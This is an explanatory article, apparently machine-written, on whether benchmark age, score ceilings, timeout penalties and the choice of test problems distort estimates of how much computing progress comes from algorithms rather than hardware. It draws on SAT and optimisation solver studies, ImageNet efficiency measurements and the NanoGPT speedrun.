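# Do Benchmark Age, Score Ceilings and the Choice of Domains Distort Estimates of Algorithmic Progress?

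## What is the algorithmic share of progress, and how is it measured?

The algorithmic share of progress is the part of a computing field's improvement that comes from better algorithms, or step-by-step methods for solving problems, rather than from more computation. For example, a chess program of today beats one from 1990 because it has a better method of searching through moves and because its computer examines far more positions per second. The algorithmic share is an estimate of how much of that gain came from the better method. It matters to forecasters because a field whose progress comes mostly from growing computation will slow down when that growth stops.

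Estimates of this kind usually rely on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare computing systems over time. In ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for computer vision, each test problem is a photograph, and the score is the percentage of photographs that a system labels correctly. Benchmarks for optimisation software more often record running time or count the test problems that a program solves within a time limit.

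Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a program achieves with a fixed amount of computation. Hardware progress is an increase in the number of operations machines perform per second or per dollar. The amount of computation can also grow because people buy more machines and run them for longer.

### Compute-equivalent gain and the share formula

Running times and accuracy scores have no unit in common, which makes it hard to compare algorithmic improvements across fields. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which computation would have had to grow to give the same improvement without the new algorithm. Suppose a new technique raises a system's benchmark score from 60% to 70% with no extra training computation.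 If researchers estimate that the system would have needed five times as much training computation to reach 70% without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Often nobody has built the larger unimproved system, so the researcher can only estimate a lower bound. Toolformer, a fairly small language model with access to a calculator and a search system, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Each such figure applies only to a particular benchmark, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make the system 20 times better in general.

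Gains from algorithms and gains from computation multiply. If an algorithm becomes 10 times better and the hardware becomes 100 times faster, the combined gain is a factor of 1,000. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, and so allow a division into shares. Writing A for the algorithmic gain and C for the growth in computation:

algorithmic share = log A / (log A + log C)

In the example, log A is 1 and log C is 2 in base 10, so the algorithmic share is one third. Any other base gives the same share. The thousandfold gain consists of three tenfold steps, one of which came from algorithms.

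*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) covers software that finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule. The researchers estimated that computers became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs, which are problems where all quantities can vary smoothly, and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, where some quantities must be whole numbers. With these figures, the formula gives an algorithmic share of 42% for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs.

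Two studies can agree on the algorithmic gain and still report very different algorithmic shares if they define C differently. For optimisation software, C normally means the speed of one computer. In machine learning, it normally means all the computation used to train a system, which has grown much faster than the hardware has improved. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Over six years, those rates would compound to factors of about 16,000 and 11. A tenfold algorithmic gain would be 19% of progress if C included all the training computation, but roughly half if it included only the improvement in chips.

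### Running old and new programs on the same machine

The most direct way to find A is to run an old program and a new one on the same computer. Running time then serves as a proxy for computation, and the ratio of the two times is the compute-equivalent gain. To find C, the experimenter runs the same program on an old computer and a new one. Koch and colleagues ran a linear programming solver from 2000 on 33 test problems, first on a Pentium III machine of that era and then on a modern desktop. The modern machine was 21 times faster on average, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47, so even the hardware gain depends to some degree on the test problem.

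Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 test problems. The old solvers on the new machine each solved between 71 and 93 problems, and the new solvers on the old machine each solved between 77 and 106. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

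Such experiments are laborious, and they work only where old programs still run. The source code of one early solver in the contest seems to be lost, and another well-known solver of the period would not run on a modern operating system. Test problems are also hard to choose. Fichte and colleagues rejected one early collection because a modern solver finished nearly all of it in under a second per problem, and they rejected recent competition problems because some were too large for the old computer. They settled on a set hard enough to be interesting but easy enough for both generations of solvers to attempt. They warn that the result might not carry over to other benchmarks.

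The equivalent experiment in machine learning is to train newer designs until they match an old system's score and measure how much less computation they need. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with the score that AlexNet, an influential image classifier, reached on ImageNet in 2012. They found that the computation required had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The estimate depends on the target score. A low target makes algorithms look unimportant because an old design can reach it with modestly more computation, but an old design may not reach a high target at any realistic scale. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that choosing an easy rather than a difficult target could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

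### Fitting a statistical model to published systems

Researchers can instead work from published results, without running the old programs again. They collect many systems, note each one's score, release date and the computation it used, and fit an equation that relates the three. If newer systems score higher than older ones that used the same computation, they attribute the difference to algorithms.

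Erdil and Besiroglu did this for roughly a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. In their equation, accuracy depends on "effective compute", which rises with the logarithm of the computation used and with the number of years since 2012. The year term represents algorithmic progress. If one year raises effective compute as much as doubling the computation would, algorithmic progress is equivalent to one doubling of computation a year. A similar term covers the number of training images. The fitted equation implied a doubling about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI summarises the result as about 45% of progress from algorithms, 45% from computation and 10% from data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a related equation to 809 language models and found a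 7.5-fold algorithmic gain common to all developers, while computation at the frontier grew roughly 5,000-fold.

This approach shows each system at the scale its designers intended, which is an advantage because some new algorithms are better only on large machines. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment in which a small version of a modern vision architecture performed badly when limited to the computation available to a 1989 network. A rerun on old hardware would therefore make that architecture look like no improvement.

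This method relies on assumptions. The year term absorbs anything that improved over time and is missing from the equation, including better training data. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed that algorithms improved at a constant rate, because they had too few systems to estimate each year separately. They say their results are not evidence that the pace was constant. Because the equation has a single rate for the whole period, it cannot be used to tell whether progress on ImageNet slowed as the benchmark aged.

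### Why the split is ambiguous when the inputs interact

The share formula gives a single answer because it assumes that A is the same on every machine, but A often varies between machines. A new algorithm may need a large memory or a long run to show its advantage, and then the new algorithm and hardware together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

The table shows an invented example, with scores in points, next to the results of the SAT contest. The SAT column gives the results for the best solver of its generation on each machine.

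| Combination | Invented score | SAT test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm, old hardware | 0 | 73 |
| New algorithm, old hardware | 4 | 106 |
| Old algorithm, new hardware | 3 | 93 |
| New algorithm, new hardware | 10 | 195 |

In the invented example, the new algorithm alone adds 4 points and the new hardware alone adds 3, but together they add 10. The extra 3 points require both changes, so the algorithmic share depends on which change is counted first, an order chosen only for the calculation. If the algorithm is counted first, it is credited with 4 of the 10 points, a share of 40%. If the hardware is counted first, it is credited with 3 points and the algorithm with the other 7, a share of 70%.

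A common remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. It averages each contribution over all the orders in which the improvements could be made. The algorithm is credited with 5.5, the average of 4 and 7, and the hardware with 4.5, the average of 6 and 3. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated their ImageNet shares with the same rule, averaging over the six possible orders of algorithms, computation and data.

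The SAT results show how large the ambiguity can be. Moving from the old pair to the new pair adds 122 solved problems. The new algorithms account for 33 of these if they come first and 102 if they come last, so their share could be anything from 27% to 84%. The Shapley average is 67.5 problems, or 55%, because it splits the joint gain equally. This is a reasonable convention, but the data don't show that an equal split is correct, and a study that reports only the average hides how wide the range is.

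Compute-equivalent gain has the same difficulty. An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress describes performance as a line that rises with computation. A new algorithm shifts the line. The gain is the same at every scale if the old and new lines are parallel, but it grows with computation if the new line is steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of computation instead of a single number. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs with 30 times as much computation. If computation grows a hundredfold, the share formula converts those two gains into algorithmic shares of 29% and 41% for the same invention.

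Algorithms also interact with one another. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Koch and colleagues describe opposite cases in optimisation software, where one simplification of a problem makes another possible. It is therefore safer to measure A for whole programs than to calculate it from the gains of individual parts. Even then, A may not have a single value. For chess, the LessWrong post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* rejects any fixed percentage because the split changes with the number of years between the old engine and the new one.

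### Grace's estimate and three suspected distortions

The best-known general answer comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If both gains are on a log scale, this corresponds to an algorithmic share between one third and one half.

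The evidence for this range was rough. Grace described the report as a collection of first glances, and did not determine how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware and how much from algorithms. For chess and Go, as Hernandez and Brown explain, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware speed improved performance, then credited software with whatever improvement Moore's law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) did not explain. Any underestimate of the hardware contribution is therefore counted as algorithmic progress. Grace recommended running historical programs on modern machines to get more reliable figures, as the later studies of SAT and optimisation solvers did. Even so, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still describes algorithmic gains across several fields as on par with those from hardware, with wide variation between fields and problem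 sizes.

Benchmark age, score ceilings and the choice of domains could each distort such estimates. Researchers may find the easiest improvements in a benchmark's first years, in which case a study of a young benchmark would show faster algorithmic progress than later years sustain. A benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice, and once the best systems are close to it, even a large algorithmic gain can barely raise the score. Fields with long, tidy records may have them partly because progress there was steady, a selection problem that Grace acknowledged.

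## Does progress on a test problem slow down as the problem ages?

Progress on a single test problem usually slows down, so the age of a benchmark affects the algorithmic share.

### The arithmetic of slowing gains

Suppose that after t years of work on a benchmark, the best program is faster than the original, on the same machine, by a factor of

(1 + t/τ)^α

The constant τ sets how long the fast early period lasts, and α sets the size of the gains. If τ is one year and α is 3, the program becomes 8 times faster in the first year, another 3.4 times faster in the second, and only 1.16 times faster in the twentieth.

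To compare this with hardware, take the natural logarithm of the total gain and divide by the number of years. The result is the average log rate. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years has a log rate of 0.35 a year throughout. The program's log rate depends on when the measurement starts and stops:

| Years measured | Algorithmic gain | Average log rate per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
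| 0 to 2 | 27 | 1.65 | 82% |
| 0 to 5 | 216 | 1.08 | 75% |
| 0 to 10 | 1,331 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 0 to 20 | 9,261 | 0.46 | 57% |
| 18 to 20 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 30% |

The algorithmic share is 82% when measured over the first two years and 57% when measured over all twenty, though nothing about the research has changed. The starting date affects the share even more than the length of the period does. A two-year period gives 82% at the start of the twenty years and 30% at the end. On a log scale, half of the twenty-year gain comes in the first three and a half years.

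None of this happens if the program improves by the same percentage every year. A constant log rate of 0.46 gives an algorithmic share of 57% over any two years and over the full twenty years.

Which pattern to expect depends partly on how much work researchers put in. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, uses an equation from growth economics called the Jones law of motion:

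growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software and I is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as A rises, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If effort stays constant, the solution is the formula above for slowing gains, with α equal to 1/β. If effort grows exponentially, efficiency can grow exponentially too, at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. A benchmark that attracts more and more researchers may therefore show no slowdown.

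For SAT solvers, *Estimating Idea Production* puts β at 0.65, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.9. That would allow an α from about 0.35 to 7, so the value of 3 is only an illustration. The estimate is also based on a single data point, a doubling of efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018. The paper derived this rate by combining Moore's law with the conclusion of Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Putting the doubling time back into the share formula would therefore give 50% by construction.

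In a more recent experiment, progress slowed while effort stayed roughly constant. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had AI agents rewrite a SAT solver over 70 rounds and tested each version on the 400 problems of the 2024 SAT competition. The agents made rapid progress in the first five to ten rounds, for example by combining the strengths of the five solvers they started from. The gains then shrank, and the agents needed about 50 rounds to overtake the human-designed winner of the 2025 competition on the 2024 problems. The improvements carried over to the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen. Their best version solved 347 of those, compared with 334 for the competition winner on the same machines.

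### From unsolvable to easy

A smooth curve leaves out the biggest change for many test problems, when somebody first solves them. Koch and colleagues describe three stages for optimisation problems. At first nobody can solve the problem, and it is almost always a better algorithm that changes this. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the running time until people regard the problem as easy. After that, any speed-up comes mostly from hardware.

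Koch and colleagues give the example of zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables. When it became public in January 2008, no program could solve it. Christian Bliek solved it in April 2009 with the commercial solver CPLEX, in 139 days. More recent programs, on a machine with 88 processor cores, took 16.5 hours, which is about 200 times faster. That speedup reflects both better software and a much larger machine. The earlier step from unsolved to solved has no finite speedup factor, and Koch and colleagues call it infinite progress. Hardware played some part in that step too, because the only suitable method needed about 256 GB of memory, which was hard to get in 2008.

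Koch and colleagues describe the three stages as what usually happens, but don't count how many problems followed the pattern. Some problems had not moved past the start of the pattern when the paper appeared. Five from a collection published in 2003 were still unsolved despite substantial effort. Fichte and colleagues rejected SAT problems from 1992 and 1993 as too easy, but their modern solver could not finish a few large ones in 900 seconds.

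Algorithmic progress on easy problems appears to stop partly because of how solving times were recorded. Koch and colleagues could measure time only to the nearest second, so they recorded anything under a second as one second. Some problems that had taken the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds took the new ones a second or less. Any further improvement on these problems can't show up in the results.

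A benchmark usually contains problems at all three stages, so the share of progress credited to algorithms depends on the mixture. If most of the problems have just become solvable, nearly all the progress will seem to come from algorithms. Twenty years later, progress on the same problems may seem to come only from faster machines.

### Repeated problems in SAT competitions

SAT solving is a good place to test this because its competitions publish running times and sometimes reuse problems. Grace studied the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Of 1,294 industrial or handmade problems, 189 appeared in two consecutive competitions and had been solved by at least one program. For each of these, Grace divided the fastest time in the later competition by the fastest time in the earlier one. The fastest time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year.

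The problems that initially took longest to solve improved the most. The log rates and algorithmic shares below are calculated from Grace's reductions, again assuming hardware growth of 0.35 a year.

| Fastest time in the earlier competition | Problems | Reduction in time per year | Log rate per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% | 0.15 | 30% |
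| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% | 0.27 | 44% |

Grace inferred that progress on each problem slows down. On this view, performance on a hard problem improves quickly until the problem becomes a medium one, and then improves at the slower rate of medium problems. Grace compared different problems instead of following each one over a long period, and the inference assumes that a problem that has become easy behaves like one that was easy from the start.

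The implied slowdown is gradual. At these rates, the solving time for a problem that takes 1,000 seconds would fall to 100 seconds in about 8 years and to one second after another 30. In the model with α at 3, by contrast, the rate of progress halves within the first year.

Some of the difference between hard and easy problems is probably luck. Running times vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If a solver happened to finish a problem unusually quickly in 2007, the problem would look easy, and its time would probably rise in 2009. The reverse would happen to a problem with an unlucky first run. Grace's results for randomly generated problems fit this pattern. The organisers draw new problems of each type for every competition, so chance matters more. Grace represented each type by its 25th percentile time, the time within which a quarter of its problems were solved. Types that had taken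 less than a second took 57% longer two years later, while types that had taken over 100 seconds took only 12% of their original time. Solvers are unlikely to have become that much worse at easy problems. The pattern disappeared at the 75th percentile.

The competition also switched in 2011 to computers with a slightly slower clock but far more memory. The hardware was identical in 2007 and 2009, and for those two years the annual reductions were 8%, 12% and 16%, so hard problems still improved about twice as fast as easy ones, though the whole range was lower.

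Over the same period, progress in the competition as a whole sped up. The average reduction was 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Grace considered this difference too large to attribute to the new machines. It was partly due to the later comparison including more hard problems. Progress across a field can evidently speed up while progress on individual problems slows down, as long as harder problems are added.

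### Problems chosen after the fact

Grace's competition figures leave out problems that no solver could finish the first time, since they have no starting time to compare with. The step from unsolvable to solved is therefore missing from them. It dominates another set of results in Grace's report, from the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, who compared five solvers released between 1994 and 2008 on nine problems. These are the times in seconds for five of the nine:

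| Problem | Posit (1994) | Grasp (1996) | Chaff (2003) | MiniSat (2003) | PicoSAT (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 348.5 | 53.66 | 39.31 |
| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 99.1 | 71.89 |
| c6288 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

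The largest improvements come early, and often take a problem from a timeout to a modest running time. On bf1355-638, the running time fell by a factor of about 15,000 between 1994 and 1996, with no measurable progress in the next twelve years. If hardware improved at 0.35 a year, the algorithmic share for this problem would be 93% over the first two years and 65% over all fourteen. On design_1, the solver from 2008 was slower than the one from 2003, though both finished in under a second.

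Grace could not tell whether all five solvers had run on the same machine. If they hadn't, the times also reflect hardware progress. Times of a few hundredths of a second leave hardly any room for measurable improvement.

A second set from Marques-Silva contains problems chosen to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had improved. The time needed to solve one of them fell from more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 1996. Grace found that sets chosen in hindsight, like this one, show significantly faster progress than the competitions do. This is to be expected, because somebody choosing problems in 2001 can see which ones went from impossible to trivial, while the organisers of a 2007 competition don't know which problems will improve by 2009. Grace therefore trusts competitions more.

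Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two sets of records also cover different periods. Marques-Silva's begin in 1994, just before conflict-driven clause learning, the most important change in the field's recent history. Older SAT solvers tried values until they reached a contradiction, then backed up and tried again. Solvers with clause learning also work out which choices led to the contradiction and add a constraint that prevents the same mistake later. Grasp introduced the idea and Chaff made it fast. The competition data that Grace analysed start in 2007, when every serious solver already worked this way. Faster progress in the earlier records could come from the choice of problems, how new they were or the invention of clause learning, and there is too little data to separate the three.

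### Old and new solvers on the same problems

Fichte and colleagues' "time leap" experiment covers a longer period under controlled conditions. They ran old and new solvers on 200 problems, using computers from 1999 and 2019.

Fichte and colleagues revised their experiment in February 2021. In the first version, they had not checked the answers from Grasp and another old solver, zChaff. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) report in *The SAT Museum* that zChaff declared one formula satisfiable within 0.1 seconds when all the sound solvers found it unsatisfiable, and they dismiss the first version as "bogus". For the revision, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers, replaced both solvers and held the modern processor at its base speed. The table gives the corrected number of problems solved by the six main solvers and by two others tested on the side, SATO and MiniSat.

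| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| SATO (2000) | 17 | 19 |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 83 | 173 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

The two groups performed about equally well. The three newest solvers solved an average of 92 problems on the old computer, and the three from 2003 solved an average of 91 on the new one. The best solver in each group solved 105. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it, the old solvers on the new computer solved 134 and the new solvers on the old computer solved 124.

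The correction narrows the range for the algorithmic share from 27–84% in the first version by Fichte and colleagues to 43–57%, based on the corrected counts for the best solvers. The corrected Shapley average is 50%.

However, that average depends on starting in 2003, when clause learning had already taken over. SATO, a solver from 2000, is of the older type. It solved 17 problems on the 1999 computer and only 19 on the 2019 one, so two decades of hardware progress barely helped it. If SATO represents the old generation, the Shapley average rises from 50% to 75%, because starting three years earlier brings the biggest improvement into the period. SATO is only one solver, but programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth show the same contrast. Knuth wrote several generations of SAT algorithm in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. The version without clause learning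 solved 6 problems on either computer, while the version with it solved 30 on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

Progress on these 200 problems also appears to slow in the later years. On the 2019 computer, the most problems any solver could solve rose by 68 between Forklift in 2003 and MiniSat in 2008, then by only 15 more by 2016. Few unsolved problems were left by then, so the slowdown may not mean that algorithms were improving more slowly. The problems date from competitions up to 2012, and developers have often used this collection for tuning, which favours the newer solvers.

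Testing old and new solvers on newer problems helps answer this question. Biere and colleagues collected most of the SAT competition winners from 2002 to 2022 and added important solvers from 1992 and 1997. They ran them on six sets of competition problems, the oldest from 2002 and the newest from 2022, using the same type of machine and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Newer solvers did better on every set. Improvement was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. Biere and colleagues were responding to claims, from Marques-Silva among others, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades.

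Recent improvements barely show on the twenty-year-old problems, though they are clear on the new ones. On the 2022 problems, the winners from 2011 onwards finish in order of release, except that the two newest are swapped. On the 2002 problems, the order is jumbled. The 2019 winner beats all three later winners, and the 2011 winner finishes above those from 2015 and 2016.

Another possible reading is that each generation of solvers is partly specialised for problems of its own time, because developers test their ideas on the problems of recent competitions. Biere and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that all of them either build solvers or help to run the competition. But no solver in their study was developed using the 2022 problems, which makes pure memorisation unlikely.

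An analysis by Lars Kotthoff in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) supports the same conclusion. Kotthoff ran the top, median and bottom solvers from each competition between 2016 and 2020 on the 2020 competition's 400 problems, using the same hardware. The median solver of 2019 beat the top solver of every earlier year, and the median solver of 2020 nearly matched the best of 2019. Solvers were therefore improving quickly on these problems, even though progress on the field's older problems had slowed.

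The competition's own scores cannot show the trend, because the organisers replace most of the problems every year. According to Yu and colleagues, the official 2025 winner solved 327 problems within 5,000 seconds each. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, or KIT (2026), reports that the 2026 winner solved 276 with the same time limit. The number fell because the newer set was different, and either smaller or harder, not because solvers got worse.

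### What to do with unsolved problems

Every comparison of running times needs a rule for problems that the old solver cannot finish within the time limit. One option is to record the limit as the running time. Another is to multiply the limit by a penalty. SAT Competition's 2026 rules, *Competition Tracks*, count each unsolved problem as twice the limit of 5,000 seconds. Such a penalty works well for ranking solvers that face the same problems on the same day, but badly for measuring progress over twenty years.

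Koch and colleagues showed this on MIPLIB 2017, a public collection of 240 mixed-integer problems. They ran the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on one modern computer and calculated the geometric mean speed-up, which averages the speed ratios on a log scale so that one huge ratio does not dominate. The algorithmic shares in the table combine each result with their estimate that hardware had become 20 times faster.

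| Time limit | Recorded time for an unsolved problem | "Speed-up" | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | the limit | 37 | 55% |
| 1 hour | 10 times the limit | 226 | 64% |
| 1 hour | 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 71% |
| 24 hours | the limit | 335 | 66% |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 | 71% |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 | 75% |

The factor ranges from 37 to 8,125, even though the solvers are the same throughout. The algorithmic share varies less, from 55% to 75%, because it depends on logarithms.

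The size of the effect depends on how many problems the old solvers fail to solve. Suppose they fail on a fraction u of the problems and the new solvers solve everything. Raising the penalty tenfold then multiplies the ratio for each failed problem by ten, so the geometric mean rises by a factor of 10^u. In the 24-hour runs, the speed-up rises almost fivefold with each tenfold increase in the penalty, which corresponds to a u of about 0.7. Koch and colleagues report a failure rate close to this, with the old solvers unable to finish 149 of the 240 problems (62%) within a day.

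A longer time limit hardly helps the old solvers finish more problems. In the whole study, only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours. The longer limit mainly increases the time recorded for each failure. Koch and colleagues point out that an experimenter can get any speed-up by including enough problems that the old programs cannot solve and letting those programs run for long enough.

They preferred to report two results separately: the speed-up on problems that both generations could solve, and the number of problems that only the new solvers could solve. On the latter, the new solvers' geometric mean running time was 104 seconds. Dividing a day by 104 seconds would suggest an 830-fold speed-up, but nobody knows whether the old solvers would have taken two days or a thousand years.

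Reporting the two results separately is honest, but it doesn't produce a single algorithmic share. A share based only on problems that both generations solved is probably too low, because it leaves out the step from unsolvable to solved, where algorithms matter most. Grace's competition figures have the same weakness. A share that includes failures depends on the experimenter's time limit as well as the quality of the algorithms.

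### What to do with easy problems

Easy problems have the opposite effect and pull the average speedup down. If an old solver takes a second and a new one takes half a second, a clock that counts in whole seconds may show no improvement. Each such problem adds a ratio of about 1 to the average.

In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, a new solver is 100 times faster than the old one on 50 problems, and both solve the other 50 so quickly that their measured times are the same. The geometric mean speed-up is 10 over all 100 problems and 100 without the easy ones. If hardware became 20 times faster over the same period, the algorithmic share of the total speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, is 43% with the easy problems and 61% without them.

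Most researchers discard some easy problems, and their choice of cutoff affects the speed-up they measure. Koch and colleagues dropped mixed-integer problems that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one. They note that a higher threshold would have produced a larger speed-up. In an earlier study of CPLEX, which they summarise, the speed-up from 1997 to 2002 averaged about 12-fold across 758 problems, but 528-fold across those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

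A strict threshold again lets luck affect the comparison. Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their test problems, which changes nothing mathematically, and measured how much work each solver then needed. The amount of work varied with the ordering, and on a single processor core it varied about twice as much for the old solvers as for the new ones. If a test set includes only problems on which the old solver was very slow, it will therefore include some on which that solver was merely unlucky, making the new solver's improvement look larger than it is. It is fairer to choose the problems before looking at either solver's times, or to run the old solver on several shuffled versions of each problem and use the average.

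## Do machine-learning benchmarks show fast early gains that later fade?

Some machine-learning benchmarks do show fast early gains that fade, but on the one with the most complete record, progress later sped up again.

Testing whether early gains on a benchmark fade requires at least two rates of progress, preferably from one benchmark in successive periods or from several benchmarks at the same age. Erdil and Besiroglu's single average for image classifiers therefore can't show whether progress slowed. The most useful studies track the computation or time needed to reach a fixed level of performance, because a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve near a benchmark's ceiling.

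### ImageNet from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* has enough detail to split its 44-fold gain on ImageNet into periods. Between 2012 and 2019, five networks successively lowered the computation needed to match AlexNet. The table uses three of these networks and the years they appeared. Log rates are calculated as in the previous section.

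| Period | Network at the end of the period | Gain over the period | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2014 | GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| 2014 to 2017 | ShuffleNet v1 | 4.9 | 0.53 |
| 2017 to 2019 | EfficientNet-b0 | 2.1 | 0.37 |

This looks like a gradual fade. If hardware improved at 0.35 a year, the algorithmic share would fall from 68% in the first period to 51% in the last. But the pattern depends on where the periods begin and end. ShuffleNet v2 brought the total gain to 25-fold in 2018. If one period ends there, the rate rises from 0.44 between 2014 and 2018 to 0.57 in the final year.

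The fast start is also doubtful. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the images, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This would change only the first period's rate, which would drop from 0.73 to 0.54, about the same as the second period's. They also smoothed the training schedule of every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient and so also inflated the first step.

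Progress on a harder target also shows no sign of fast early gains. The computation needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years. Efficiency therefore doubled every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for the AlexNet target.

### Shorter records in translation and games

Hernandez and Brown made similar comparisons for three younger tasks.

| Task | Efficiency gain | Period | Doubling time |
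|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, level of a 2014 system | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, level of a 2016 system | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The younger tasks improved much faster, but they were also measured over the shortest periods. Progress will look fast over a short period that ends with a breakthrough. In Go, the eightfold gain amounts to three doublings, which would take four years at the ImageNet pace. If Go programs had then made no progress for three years, their average rate would have fallen to that of ImageNet.

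The Go and Dota systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Each comparison covers two efforts by one research group, and the second can avoid work the first had to do. OpenAI's original Dota system trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks. Some of the fivefold saving came from the second system not having to keep adapting to such changes. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those for image recognition and translation, where a large community did the work.

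Progress in translation may have accelerated. The gain was 61-fold over the three years ending with the Transformer in 2017, and ninefold in a separate comparison covering only the last of those years. Dividing the first gain by the second leaves about sevenfold for the first two years, which is a log rate of 1.0 a year, compared with 2.2 in the final year. The division is rough because the two comparisons use different target levels, but the largest improvement still seems to have come in the final year.

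### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, provides a much more detailed record. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web pages, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. That matches the loss of a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Since the chips and the text stay the same, faster times come from better algorithms and software.

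Jordan (2024) lists the early records in *Modded-NanoGPT*, starting at 45 minutes in May 2024. Wang (2026) reported a later record of 77.3 seconds in June 2026. Brunborg (2026) announced a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 that October in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

| Period | Time at start (seconds) | Time at end (seconds) | Speed-up | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 2,700 | 176 | 15.3 | 4.1 |
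| February 2025 to June 2026 | 180 | 77.3 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| June to October 2026, before Brunborg's run | 77.3 | 39.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Brunborg's run, October 2026 | 39.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | – |

The second period starts from a slightly slower time because the organisers changed the timing rules.

A study that ended in June 2026 would have found that the early gains clearly faded. The log rate fell by 85% after the first eight months. If hardware improved at 0.35 a year, the algorithmic share would have been 92% in the first period and 64% in the second.

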